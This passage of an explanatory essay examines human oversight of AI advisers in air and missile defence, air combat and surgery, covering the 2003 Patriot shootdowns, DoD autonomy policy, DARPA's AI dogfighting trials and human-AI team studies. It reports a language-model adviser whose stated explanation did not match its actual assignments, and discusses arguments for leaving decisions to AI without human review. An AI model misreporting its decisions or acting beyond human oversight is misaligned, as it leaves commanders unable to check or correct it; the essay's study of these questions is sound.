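Suppose two threats valued at 10 and 6 are approaching, and the crew has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. The main options are as follows.

| Sent at the first threat | Sent at the second | Held back | Expected loss |
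|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 6 ≈ 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 ≈ 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8 |

The best plan is to fire two interceptors at the first threat and one at the second. Holding one back raises the expected loss by 2.1, so it is worthwhile only if the crew may need that interceptor later. If a third threat, also valued at 10, will follow with probability q, and the crew will have nothing else to fire at it, an interceptor in reserve reduces the expected loss from that threat by q × 10 × 0.7 = 7q. This exceeds 2.1 only if q is above 0.3.

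If there is time to see the result of each shot, the crew can fire one interceptor at each threat and then fire the last one at whichever survives, or at the first threat if both do. Air-defence planners call this "shoot-look-shoot". It reduces the expected loss to about 1.8, and in 49% of cases the crew destroys both threats and still has an interceptor left.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If a decoy that fools one interceptor would fool them all, a second shot at the same threat does not improve the chance of a hit. Sending two interceptors at the first threat would then leave an expected loss of 4.8, the same as sending one and holding the other back.

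The best assignment also depends on the goal. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender who fires a fixed number of shots per round and learns only afterwards which threats survived. They considered three goals: clearing all threats as soon as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats that other shots would have destroyed anyway. But with two shots per round, spreading them evenly is optimal for all three goals.

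The standard formula, which minimises expected loss, can favour a plan that has no chance of stopping every threat. Suppose a crew faces two threats and has two shots, which it must assign before seeing either result. One threat would cause a loss of 10 if it got through, and each shot at it has a 0.3 chance of hitting. The other would cause a loss of 1, and each shot at it has a 0.8 chance. Firing both shots at the first threat gives an expected loss of 5.9, compared with 7.2 for one shot at each. But only one shot at each can destroy both threats, with a 24% chance. A crew defending a ship that a single hit could sink might reasonably prefer that plan.

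Finding the best assignment of weapons to threats is hard for computers when there are many of each. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving the formula in its original form for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, but recent methods can handle more than 10,000 of each by restating the problem. A single battery's problem is far smaller, and the hard part for its crew is usually supplying the values, the hit chances and a forecast of what will come next.

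### When the officer and the adviser expect different futures

An adviser and an officer can both reason correctly and still disagree. Suppose the adviser learned in a simulator where no attack included a further wave. It has in effect learned that q = 0, so it recommends firing all three interceptors. The officer has read an intelligence report about another launcher and puts q at 0.5. By the officer's estimate, firing all three gives an expected loss of 2.7 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.7, while holding one back gives 4.8 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.3.

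It might help if the adviser displayed its threshold, which is to hold one interceptor back if the chance of another threat is above 30%. The officer could compare that figure with intelligence the adviser lacks, or correct the adviser's assumption by entering a different q and get a new plan. Only a trial could show whether people can use such a display under pressure. More training in the same simulator would not settle the disagreement. Neither would an explanation that listed the threats' values and the hit chances, since the officer and the adviser already agree on those.

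Without one, an officer may conclude that the adviser wastes interceptors. In the Hanabi experiment, experienced players judged a learned partner most harshly, and Lincoln Laboratory's researchers expected the same from experienced crews.

Developers could instead train the adviser to copy experienced officers. But a recording of the officer in this example would show only two threats, three interceptors and a decision to hold one back. If the recording left out the intelligence report, the adviser would learn that officers sometimes hold an interceptor back, but not when to do so. It would also copy any mistakes the officers had learned in training, and such mistakes contributed to two shootdowns in 2003.

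### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as it began its descent. The system showed it heading straight for the battery, signalled it to identify itself and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

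The inquiry found many contributing causes, including these:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
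- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British account explains more because it shows why that failure was enough to make a landing jet look like a missile.

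Ben Shneiderman's criticism of autonomy-first design does not fully fit this case, because people decided to launch. But they had little to go on besides the software's classification, and they had been trained to trust it. Requiring a person's approval gives little protection if that person cannot independently check the machine's output.

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown came after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. The software could still track and classify threats, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready, which gave the commanders time for a second look.

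Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

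The standby setting gave commanders some control that Patriot's designers had not provided, but it was safe only if everyone remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A display at headquarters showing that the order would launch an interceptor might have prevented the mistake.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively, preparing its crews badly and not recognising that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes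 of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper and later led the Army's work on keeping Patriot operators alert. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and training that taught operators to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for the war in Iraq. It also blamed the identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and weak links between air-defence systems.

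### Why trusting the software seemed reasonable

The crews had some reason to trust Patriot, because it did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. The actual false-alarm rate is not public, but the example shows how software that is right about nearly every aircraft can often be wrong when it recommends firing. Crews therefore have to consider how many friendly aircraft are nearby, as well as the software's overall accuracy, when judging how far to trust an alarm.

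The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. He wants crews to train on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But in 2017, Hawley reported that tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents, especially in unscripted situations.

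Tighter control can also make missile defence too slow. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile. The rule was never tested because no more missiles came.

### What US policy requires

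American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must show the system's status and make clear which actions the system will take and which the operator must take, information that the tactical director in the F/A-18 case needed.

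Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this review, and two of the exemptions matter here:

- weapons that operators supervise and that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided that the targets are objects rather than people
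- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, provided that they have no autonomous mode.

A learned adviser for missile defence could fall under either exemption, depending on whether the weapon fires by itself or waits for an officer. The rules on judgement and testing would still apply. But the first exemption depends on what the weapon is *intended* to shoot at, and in 2003 Patriot's software misclassified crewed aircraft as missiles.

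The phrase "appropriate levels" is also vague. Hawley says that an older requirement for "positive human control" was never clearly defined and had little effect, because developers could claim to meet it by putting someone at the console. The terms are still disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

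### A learned adviser for drone attacks

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained an agent to choose targets during an attack by 50 explosive drones. Four weapons defend three zones worth 2, 5 and 10 points. The drones differ in speed, size and explosive power. The sensors sometimes misjudge them; for example, the sensors recognise a drone with a large explosive charge only 70% of the time. At each decision, the agent picks a target for every weapon. When a drone hits a zone, the agent loses points equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value.

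Palmas compared the agent with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. The drones did 52.1% of the possible damage under the rule and 40.7% under the agent, a reduction of about 22%. The agent also kept the weapons locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rule.

The rule was a rather weak baseline. It ranked drones by explosive power and by their distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' size and value, but did not use speed or direction. Two equally powerful drones at the same point therefore ranked equally even if one was flying three times as fast. The agent also received each drone's position from a moment earlier, so it could work out the drone's speed and direction. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better information rather than from learning. A fairer test would compare the agent with a rule that accounts for time to impact.

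Palmas presents the agent as decision support that would give operators a ranked list of targets to approve or change. No operators tested it, and Palmas leaves those trials to future work. The simulated attack may also be too fast for operators to review the list. A drone that starts 130 metres from the centre of a zone and flies straight towards it at 30 metres per second arrives in just over four seconds. Nobody could repeatedly review targets for four weapons in that time. An operator would have to set priorities beforehand and then supervise, a role that Hawley says people perform badly.

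The simulator also leaves out two of the hardest decisions in air defence. Every object in it is hostile, so the agent never has to tell a friendly aircraft from a threat. The weapons recharge after each shot and every game ends with the first swarm, so the agent has no reason to save ammunition for a second attack. An experienced officer could reasonably distrust the agent's advice on both matters, even if it scored well in the simulator.

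### A language model as adviser

An adviser could also use knowledge from outside the simulator. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Johannes Autenrieb and Ole Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, assign ten interceptors to ten targets that threatened three sites. At regular intervals, a program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. The model returned a list of targets, one for each interceptor, in one to two seconds. The program checked the list, queried the model again if the list was malformed, and switched to a conventional algorithm if the errors continued.

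In the simulation, the interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached a protected zone. Conventional algorithms did about as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann think the model's advantage is that it is adaptable and can generate explanations of its decisions. They also did not have to set weights for distance, speed and priority by hand.

However, the test was too easy to show much adaptability. The targets did not manoeuvre, and there were enough interceptors for all of them. The starting assignment could come from a conventional algorithm, and the model had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A program that never changed a good starting assignment might have done as well. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, but only a harder test could show whether that matters for this task.

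The paper's sample exchange also shows how an explanation could mislead an officer. The model's explanation describes reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but its list of targets is identical to the previous assignment. The sample only illustrates a possible reply, so the mismatch may be a slip in preparing the paper. But in real use, an officer who read the explanation without checking the list would believe that two interceptors had new targets. The program checks only whether the list is valid, so an adviser of this kind would also need a check that its explanation matches its decision.

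### The Pentagon's request

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to support an earlier stage of the process. The unit wants to combine fragmented sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats, quickly enough to guide decisions, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of threats up to date, according to the request.

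Better classification might prevent more accidents than better assignment. Both 2003 shootdowns began with a false track or a wrong label, and no assignment method can correct for a friendly aircraft that the software lists as a missile. But an adviser that combines many sensors can make errors harder to notice. If the display shows a single confident label, the operator cannot see that two sensors disagreed or that an aircraft failed to answer an identification signal. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed data from more sensors, but they also needed to know how weak the evidence for the label was.

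### Testing advisers with crews

Neither Palmas nor Autenrieb and Ostermann tested their advisers with the people who would use them. No public trial has compared how well serving crews defend against simulated attacks with a learned adviser, with a rule-based one and without any. Armed forces may have run such trials in secret, since even the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether an adviser that reduces damage in a simulator also helps a crew.

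Such a trial would need friendly aircraft, broken transponders and long quiet periods, as well as attacks. It should record how often crews accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because an average score could hide both errors. It should also include attacks in which the officers have information that the adviser lacks, for example that a second wave is likely.

A trial with crews would be too small to show that the adviser's errors are rare enough. If 500 friendly flights passed without a misidentification, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, the software could still misidentify about 250 of the 41,000 sorties flown in 2003. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 41,000 would take about 123,000 flights without an error, which only automated testing could provide. In trials with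 crews, researchers would instead have to plant errors in the adviser's output and measure how many the crews catch before they fire.

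## Air combat and the argument over keeping people in the team

Learned agents have already flown fighter jets, whereas learned advisers for missile-defence crews have, as far as the public record shows, been used only in simulators. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop such agents and increase pilots' trust in them. According to DARPA's official programme description, *ACE*, a person would set the strategy and choose the targets and weapons, while the agent handled the manoeuvres and tactics of each fight. The pilot would become a mission commander, directing several uncrewed aircraft from a crewed one.

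This plan gives the agent its own role and a shared goal, but it does not clearly provide for mutual adjustment. An agent could fill its role without changing how it flies when the pilot is overloaded or has misunderstood the situation.

### The 2020 simulated dogfights

DARPA first held a contest in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams built agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. Johns Hopkins APL, where Cyclone was later developed, ran the contest and supplied practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory trained the best of these opponents by self-play. Each new version fought earlier versions of itself and faced the more skilled ones more often. When the new version won often enough, the program added a copy of it to the pool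 of opponents and moved training a step closer to the full task.

Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, developed the winning agent. It had practised in billions of simulated dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest. In August 2020 it fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The agent won all five fights, mostly with fast and very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft met, and Banger survived the first passes only in the fifth.

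The agent received perfect information about the state of both aircraft, an advantage that DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed information intended to match the agent's, but a person has to read a display while flying, whereas a program can use every number at once.

The contest also didn't test teamwork, because every agent fought alone. Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". Pilots may well respect an agent that beats one of their best, but respect for an agent's skill may not make people want to work with it. Some Hanabi players firmly rejected a learned partner even though they had scored more with it.

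### Learned pilots in real aircraft

In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot on board was ready to take over. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the flights had no major problems, but the agents' results differed somewhat from those in simulation.

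In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against real F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and neither had turned, they would have collided in just over a second. A safety pilot therefore had to judge the agent's path well in advance.

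The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, since even 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with takeovers on up to about 13% of flights.

The public evidence about the agents' fighting skill is weaker still. According to Aerospace America, the Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won. The opponents were also easier to fight than real enemies. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. An enemy does not share its position, so in combat an agent would have to estimate it from incomplete and sometimes misleading data.

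The people aboard the X-62A were there to watch the agent and take over if necessary. This supervision tests little of the partnership DARPA has in mind, in which the pilot runs a wider battle and leaves the dogfight to the agent.

### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA studied that partnership separately, in flights with an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out control inputs generated by an AI agent, so it seemed to the test pilot in the back seat that the agent was flying. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the test pilot's physical responses as clues to how much the pilot trusted the agent. The researchers also recorded the time per disengagement, a measure modelled on the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving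 cars report.

Both measures are ambiguous. A racing heart may come from distrust, a hard turn or a demanding task. A long time between disengagements may mean that the pilot rightly trusts the agent or has stopped monitoring it. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100 minutes. One pilot stops it every time, but another misses eight of the mistakes. The first pilot averages ten minutes per disengagement and the second averages 50, so the less attentive pilot appears to trust the agent more. To measure trust calibration, researchers would have to record whether each intervention was necessary and how many necessary ones the pilot missed.

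In January 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School held another trust test in simulators and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's 2023 announcement describes these methods but gives no results, so it is hard to tell whether the programme increased pilots' trust or whether their trust matched what the agents could do.

### From test aircraft to uncrewed wingmen

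The Air Force has since fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of these jets was in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The next tests will involve several aircraft and fights beyond visual range, where the agents must rely on sensors. James Valpiani, the programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

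DARPA expects this work to support Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would accompany crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Up to six designs could advance in the programme's second round, and their concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

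An uncrewed wingman will have no safety pilot. Its commander will sit in another aircraft, possibly directing several wingmen while also fighting, and will not be able to feel a bad turn begin or take the controls. Observability and directability will depend on what the wingman reports and which commands it accepts. The X-62A flights could not fully test this because they had pilots on board.

### The DASH experiments

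ACE leaves the choice of targets and weapons to people, but the Air Force has also tried AI on that work. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in 2025, staff worked on simulated battle problems with and without software that proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft or weapon to send against a target. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as people working alone. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the effort, cautioned that the extra options were not all necessarily viable.

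The software's reported quality was much better in the third experiment. According to the Air Force, 97% of the best program's proposals were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's proposals. People typically took about 19 minutes. But this compares the best of several programs with people in general, and the announcement did not give the judges' scoring criteria. It also did not identify the tools as reinforcement-learning agents, so the results are evidence about AI planning software in general rather than about learned partners.

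The number of options the software proposes is a poor measure of how much it helps, because an officer still has to choose between them. Checking 30 proposals at 20 seconds each takes ten minutes, which uses up much of the time the software saved. The officer could check only the top few, but would then depend on the software's ranking as well as its proposals.

### Kendall's argument and the discussion of trust

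In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in an F-16 flown by a machine-learning system. The aircraft flew at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet, according to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024). At a Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies discussion in July 2026, Kendall argued that machines can outperform human operators in some situations. His conclusion for those situations became the headline of *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026). Kendall also said that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and uncrewed wingmen, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026).

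Javorsek had made a more limited argument five years earlier. Javorsek (2021, slides in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*) called the person's place in the system "debatable", but said it was beyond debate that pilots without AI assistance would lose to opponents who had it. This supports giving pilots AI assistance, but Kendall's conclusion also requires that the person's involvement makes the result worse, or at least doesn't improve it enough to justify the delay.

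Other reports discussed trust in September 2026, though not in direct reply to Kendall. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Permissions bear directly on responsibility. However often an agent wins, if it acts before anyone can review its decision, a commander has to decide in advance what it may attack, where and for how long, and it should be clear who answers for a mistake.

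At a conference the same month, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons that disable drones, said that an operator's trust in the system is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to act. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people to approve decisions at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. The panellists conceded that it is hard to build trust while the industry is still working out its own policies on AI. They also argued that the US military must prepare for enemy agents that operate with less oversight. Hiatt has a commercial interest in such systems, but he is right about how little time operators have, as missile-defence crews already know. People can still set limits before an attack, so the lack of time does not mean they should have less control overall.

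### The 2021 team-composition study

Some of the most direct evidence on whether people make a team worse comes from *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), in which teams of three handled emergencies in a simulated city in a game called NeoCITIES. One player controlled the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials unit. A tanker collision, for example, required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Teams scored more for sending the right vehicles quickly, and some emergencies needed them in a particular order.

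The researchers trained one agent by reinforcement learning over 200,000 rounds, with copies of itself filling all three roles. It earned rewards for moving vehicles closer to suitable events. They then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and compared four kinds of team, ten of each: three people, two people and an agent, one person and two agents, and three agents. Each team played five rounds of five minutes. People could send each other text messages, but the agent could neither send nor read them.

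Mixed teams scored about 17% less than all-AI teams but roughly twice as much as all-human teams. Mixed teams with one agent scored almost the same as those with two.

The all-human teams scored lowest, but their members felt most coordinated. On a questionnaire that measured how far people thought their team had a shared understanding, on a scale from 0 to 100, all-human teams averaged 74.8, teams with one agent 43.8 and teams with two agents 43.0. (The paper's summary puts mixed teams 58% below all-human ones, but by these averages they were about 42% below.) Across all the teams, those that felt more coordinated scored lower, but this pattern comes largely from the all-human teams, so it doesn't show that a sense of shared understanding harms a team.

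The agent helped people even though it had never trained with any, unlike many self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked. The task probably explains the difference. Everyone could see the emergencies and which vehicles each one needed, so the players needed few conventions. The agent could help by quickly sending the right truck, whether or not its partners understood it.

The study gives Kendall only partial support. The people were beginners with brief instructions and 25 minutes of play, while the agent had practised the same game 200,000 times. Trained dispatchers might have done much better. An agent also took the hazardous-materials role in every team with two people, and in teams with one person a second agent took the fire service. McNeese and colleagues say this should not matter because the roles carried equal responsibility, but they did not test it. If hazardous materials was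 the hardest role for people, replacing that player would bring most of the benefit, which would explain why a second agent added so little.

### When a combination beats its better member

A single game can't show how often people hold a capable machine back. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

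Adding an AI system usually improved results when people were the stronger of the two, but adding people to a stronger system usually made its results worse. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 69%.

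The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people had to choose between given options, as they also must in many combat decisions. The combinations did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but there were too few of these results to show that they beat the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' average may not hold for every team. Most of the experiments concerned advice on separate decisions, whereas a pilot and a wingman act at the same time and affect each other's next move. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, and AI systems are now much stronger. The AI will therefore outperform the person in more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person in such cases tended to make performance worse.

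### How overriding correct advice lowers the score

A team can score below its stronger member because the weaker member has to know when to intervene. Suppose an agent recommends attacking 1,000 aircraft, of which 900 are hostile and 100 are friendly. If pilots always follow its advice, 900 decisions are right. A pilot judging the same aircraft without the agent would get 750 right.

Now let the pilot approve or veto each recommendation. The pilot is sceptical and vetoes 40 of the 100 attacks on friendly aircraft, but also 135 of the 900 attacks on hostile ones. The number of right decisions is

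900 − 135 + 40 = 805.

The team did better than the pilot alone but worse than the agent alone. The pilot caught a good share of the agent's errors, but the agent's correct recommendations outnumbered its errors nine to one, so even a modest rate of mistaken vetoes did more harm than the correct vetoes prevented.

In general, if the agent is right with probability p, and the pilot vetoes a share o of its correct recommendations and a share c of its wrong ones, the team is right with probability

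p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c.

This exceeds p only if (1 − p)c is greater than po. In the example, a pilot who catches 40% of the errors can veto at most 4.4% of the correct recommendations before the team becomes less accurate than the agent alone. If the agent were right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.4%. A more accurate agent therefore needs a more selective supervisor. The pilot can be that selective only by knowing something that distinguishes the agent's errors from its correct recommendations, for example that a friendly flight is due on a certain route.

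The calculation also treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, which is rarely true in combat. The pilot's vetoes saved 40 friendly aircraft and let 135 hostile ones go. If attacking a friendly aircraft is more than about 3.4 times as bad as missing a hostile one (135 ÷ 40), the team with the pilot is better despite its lower score. If hostile aircraft are about to bomb a city, leaving the pilot out could be better.

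Kendall's argument is strongest for manoeuvring in a dogfight, where decisions take fractions of a second and a learned agent has beaten an expert pilot, at least in simulation. It is weaker for deciding whom to attack, because each agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials faced a single opponent that was an enemy by definition. The 5–0 result is therefore no evidence that the winning agent could tell friend from foe. ACE's original division of work, which leaves targets to the person, fits this evidence better than a general rule to let the AI act. But that division is justified only if the person catches enough serious errors to outweigh the correct decisions they wrongly veto, and neither time per disengagement nor a pilot's heart rate can measure that.

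## Surgery

A pilot can in principle leave a whole dogfight to an agent, but a surgeon and an assistant work on the same few centimetres of tissue and must keep adjusting to each other. Surgery is easier to study than combat, because a real surgeon can work with an agent on a silicone model or an animal organ without putting a patient at risk.

### Who moves the instruments

In keyhole surgery, surgeons work through small cuts with long, rod-shaped instruments while watching a screen. A keyhole operation on the abdomen takes at least two trained surgeons, who together handle three to five instruments, including the camera (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2021, *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). While one cuts or stitches, another holds the camera or pulls the tissue taut.

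With a surgical robot, one surgeon can do all of this, but not all at once. The most widely used robot, the da Vinci, only reproduces movements that the surgeon makes at a console, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. The surgeon moves two instruments at a time while the others stay still. To shift the camera or tighten the tissue again, the surgeon has to stop operating and switch to another arm, which takes time and can be tiring. An agent that controlled the idle arms could remove these interruptions.

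Surgeons and machines can divide the work in four ways:

- Teleoperation: the surgeon makes every movement and the robot copies it.
- Shared control: the surgeon and an agent both move the same instrument.
- Autonomous assistant: an agent moves its own instrument, such as the camera, while the surgeon operates with the others.
- Autonomous operator: an agent carries out a step that the surgeon would normally do, and the surgeon supervises.

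Shared control is close to the blended control in the Lunar Lander studies. An autonomous assistant is closer to partitioned control, except that the surgeon can take back the assistant's instrument. These two arrangements need the most teaming intelligence. A teleoperated robot makes no decisions of its own that must be coordinated with the surgeon's, and an autonomous operator may need little from the surgeon until something goes wrong.

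Researchers usually grade surgical robots on a different scale, from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). The surgeon's role changes most at levels 3 and 4, as defined in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). At level 3, the robot proposes several plans, the surgeon chooses or revises one, and the robot carries it out. At level 4, the robot chooses the plan itself. The surgeon must approve it and supervise, but the robot must be able to finish without help.

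Few robots in hospitals are that independent. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that of 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023, 86% were at level 1, where the robot only assists, 6% were at level 3, and none were at level 4 or 5. The AquaBeam, a level 2 robot, removes prostate tissue by itself but follows the surgeon's plan.

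The scale measures how much a robot does alone, which is a poor guide to how well it works with a surgeon. A robot can even score higher by needing the surgeon less. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning* notes that a growing number of experts think it is a mistake to treat autonomy as progress towards replacing the surgeon.

### Camera holders and other assistants

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of autonomous assistants for keyhole surgery that report how the assistant affected the people using it. The review includes 32 of the 96 papers assessed in full. It excludes 41 because they did not report on human factors, by far the most common reason for exclusion.

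About 70% of the 32 studies were about guiding the camera. This is a sensible place to start, because aiming a camera badly spoils the view but doesn't injure the patient. Early systems kept the camera on the tip of the surgeon's instrument. Later ones respond to gestures or spoken commands, or change their behaviour when they recognise a new phase of the operation. In one study, a camera that did this reduced the time for a practice task by about 25%. The remaining studies gave the agent a tool, for example to pull tissue taut, pass a needle or suck up blood.

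The studies mostly reported good effects on people, with less mental effort and shorter task times. But 62% of the studies used phantoms (artificial models of body parts), 19% used simulations and 19% used tissue removed from the body. None tested an assistant on a living patient, so the results give little evidence about heavy bleeding or unusual anatomy.

Colan and colleagues identified the surgeon's preferences as a challenge in 20 of the 32 studies. Surgeons want different things from an assistant, depending on their training, experience and approach to the operation. Some systems learn a surgeon's preferences from demonstrations, but they often need so much tuning for each surgeon that they would be impractical in a hospital. In the notation used earlier, a camera agent has to achieve a high J(A, H) for many different H, usually with little data on each.

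In one of the studies, less experienced surgeons benefited more from an automatic camera and rated it as more usable. Similarly, experts in the 2021 Hanabi experiment judged the learned agent more harshly than novices did. A single camera study can't show whether the cause is the same. Experienced surgeons may dislike how the automatic camera behaves, or they may control the camera so well themselves that they have less to gain.

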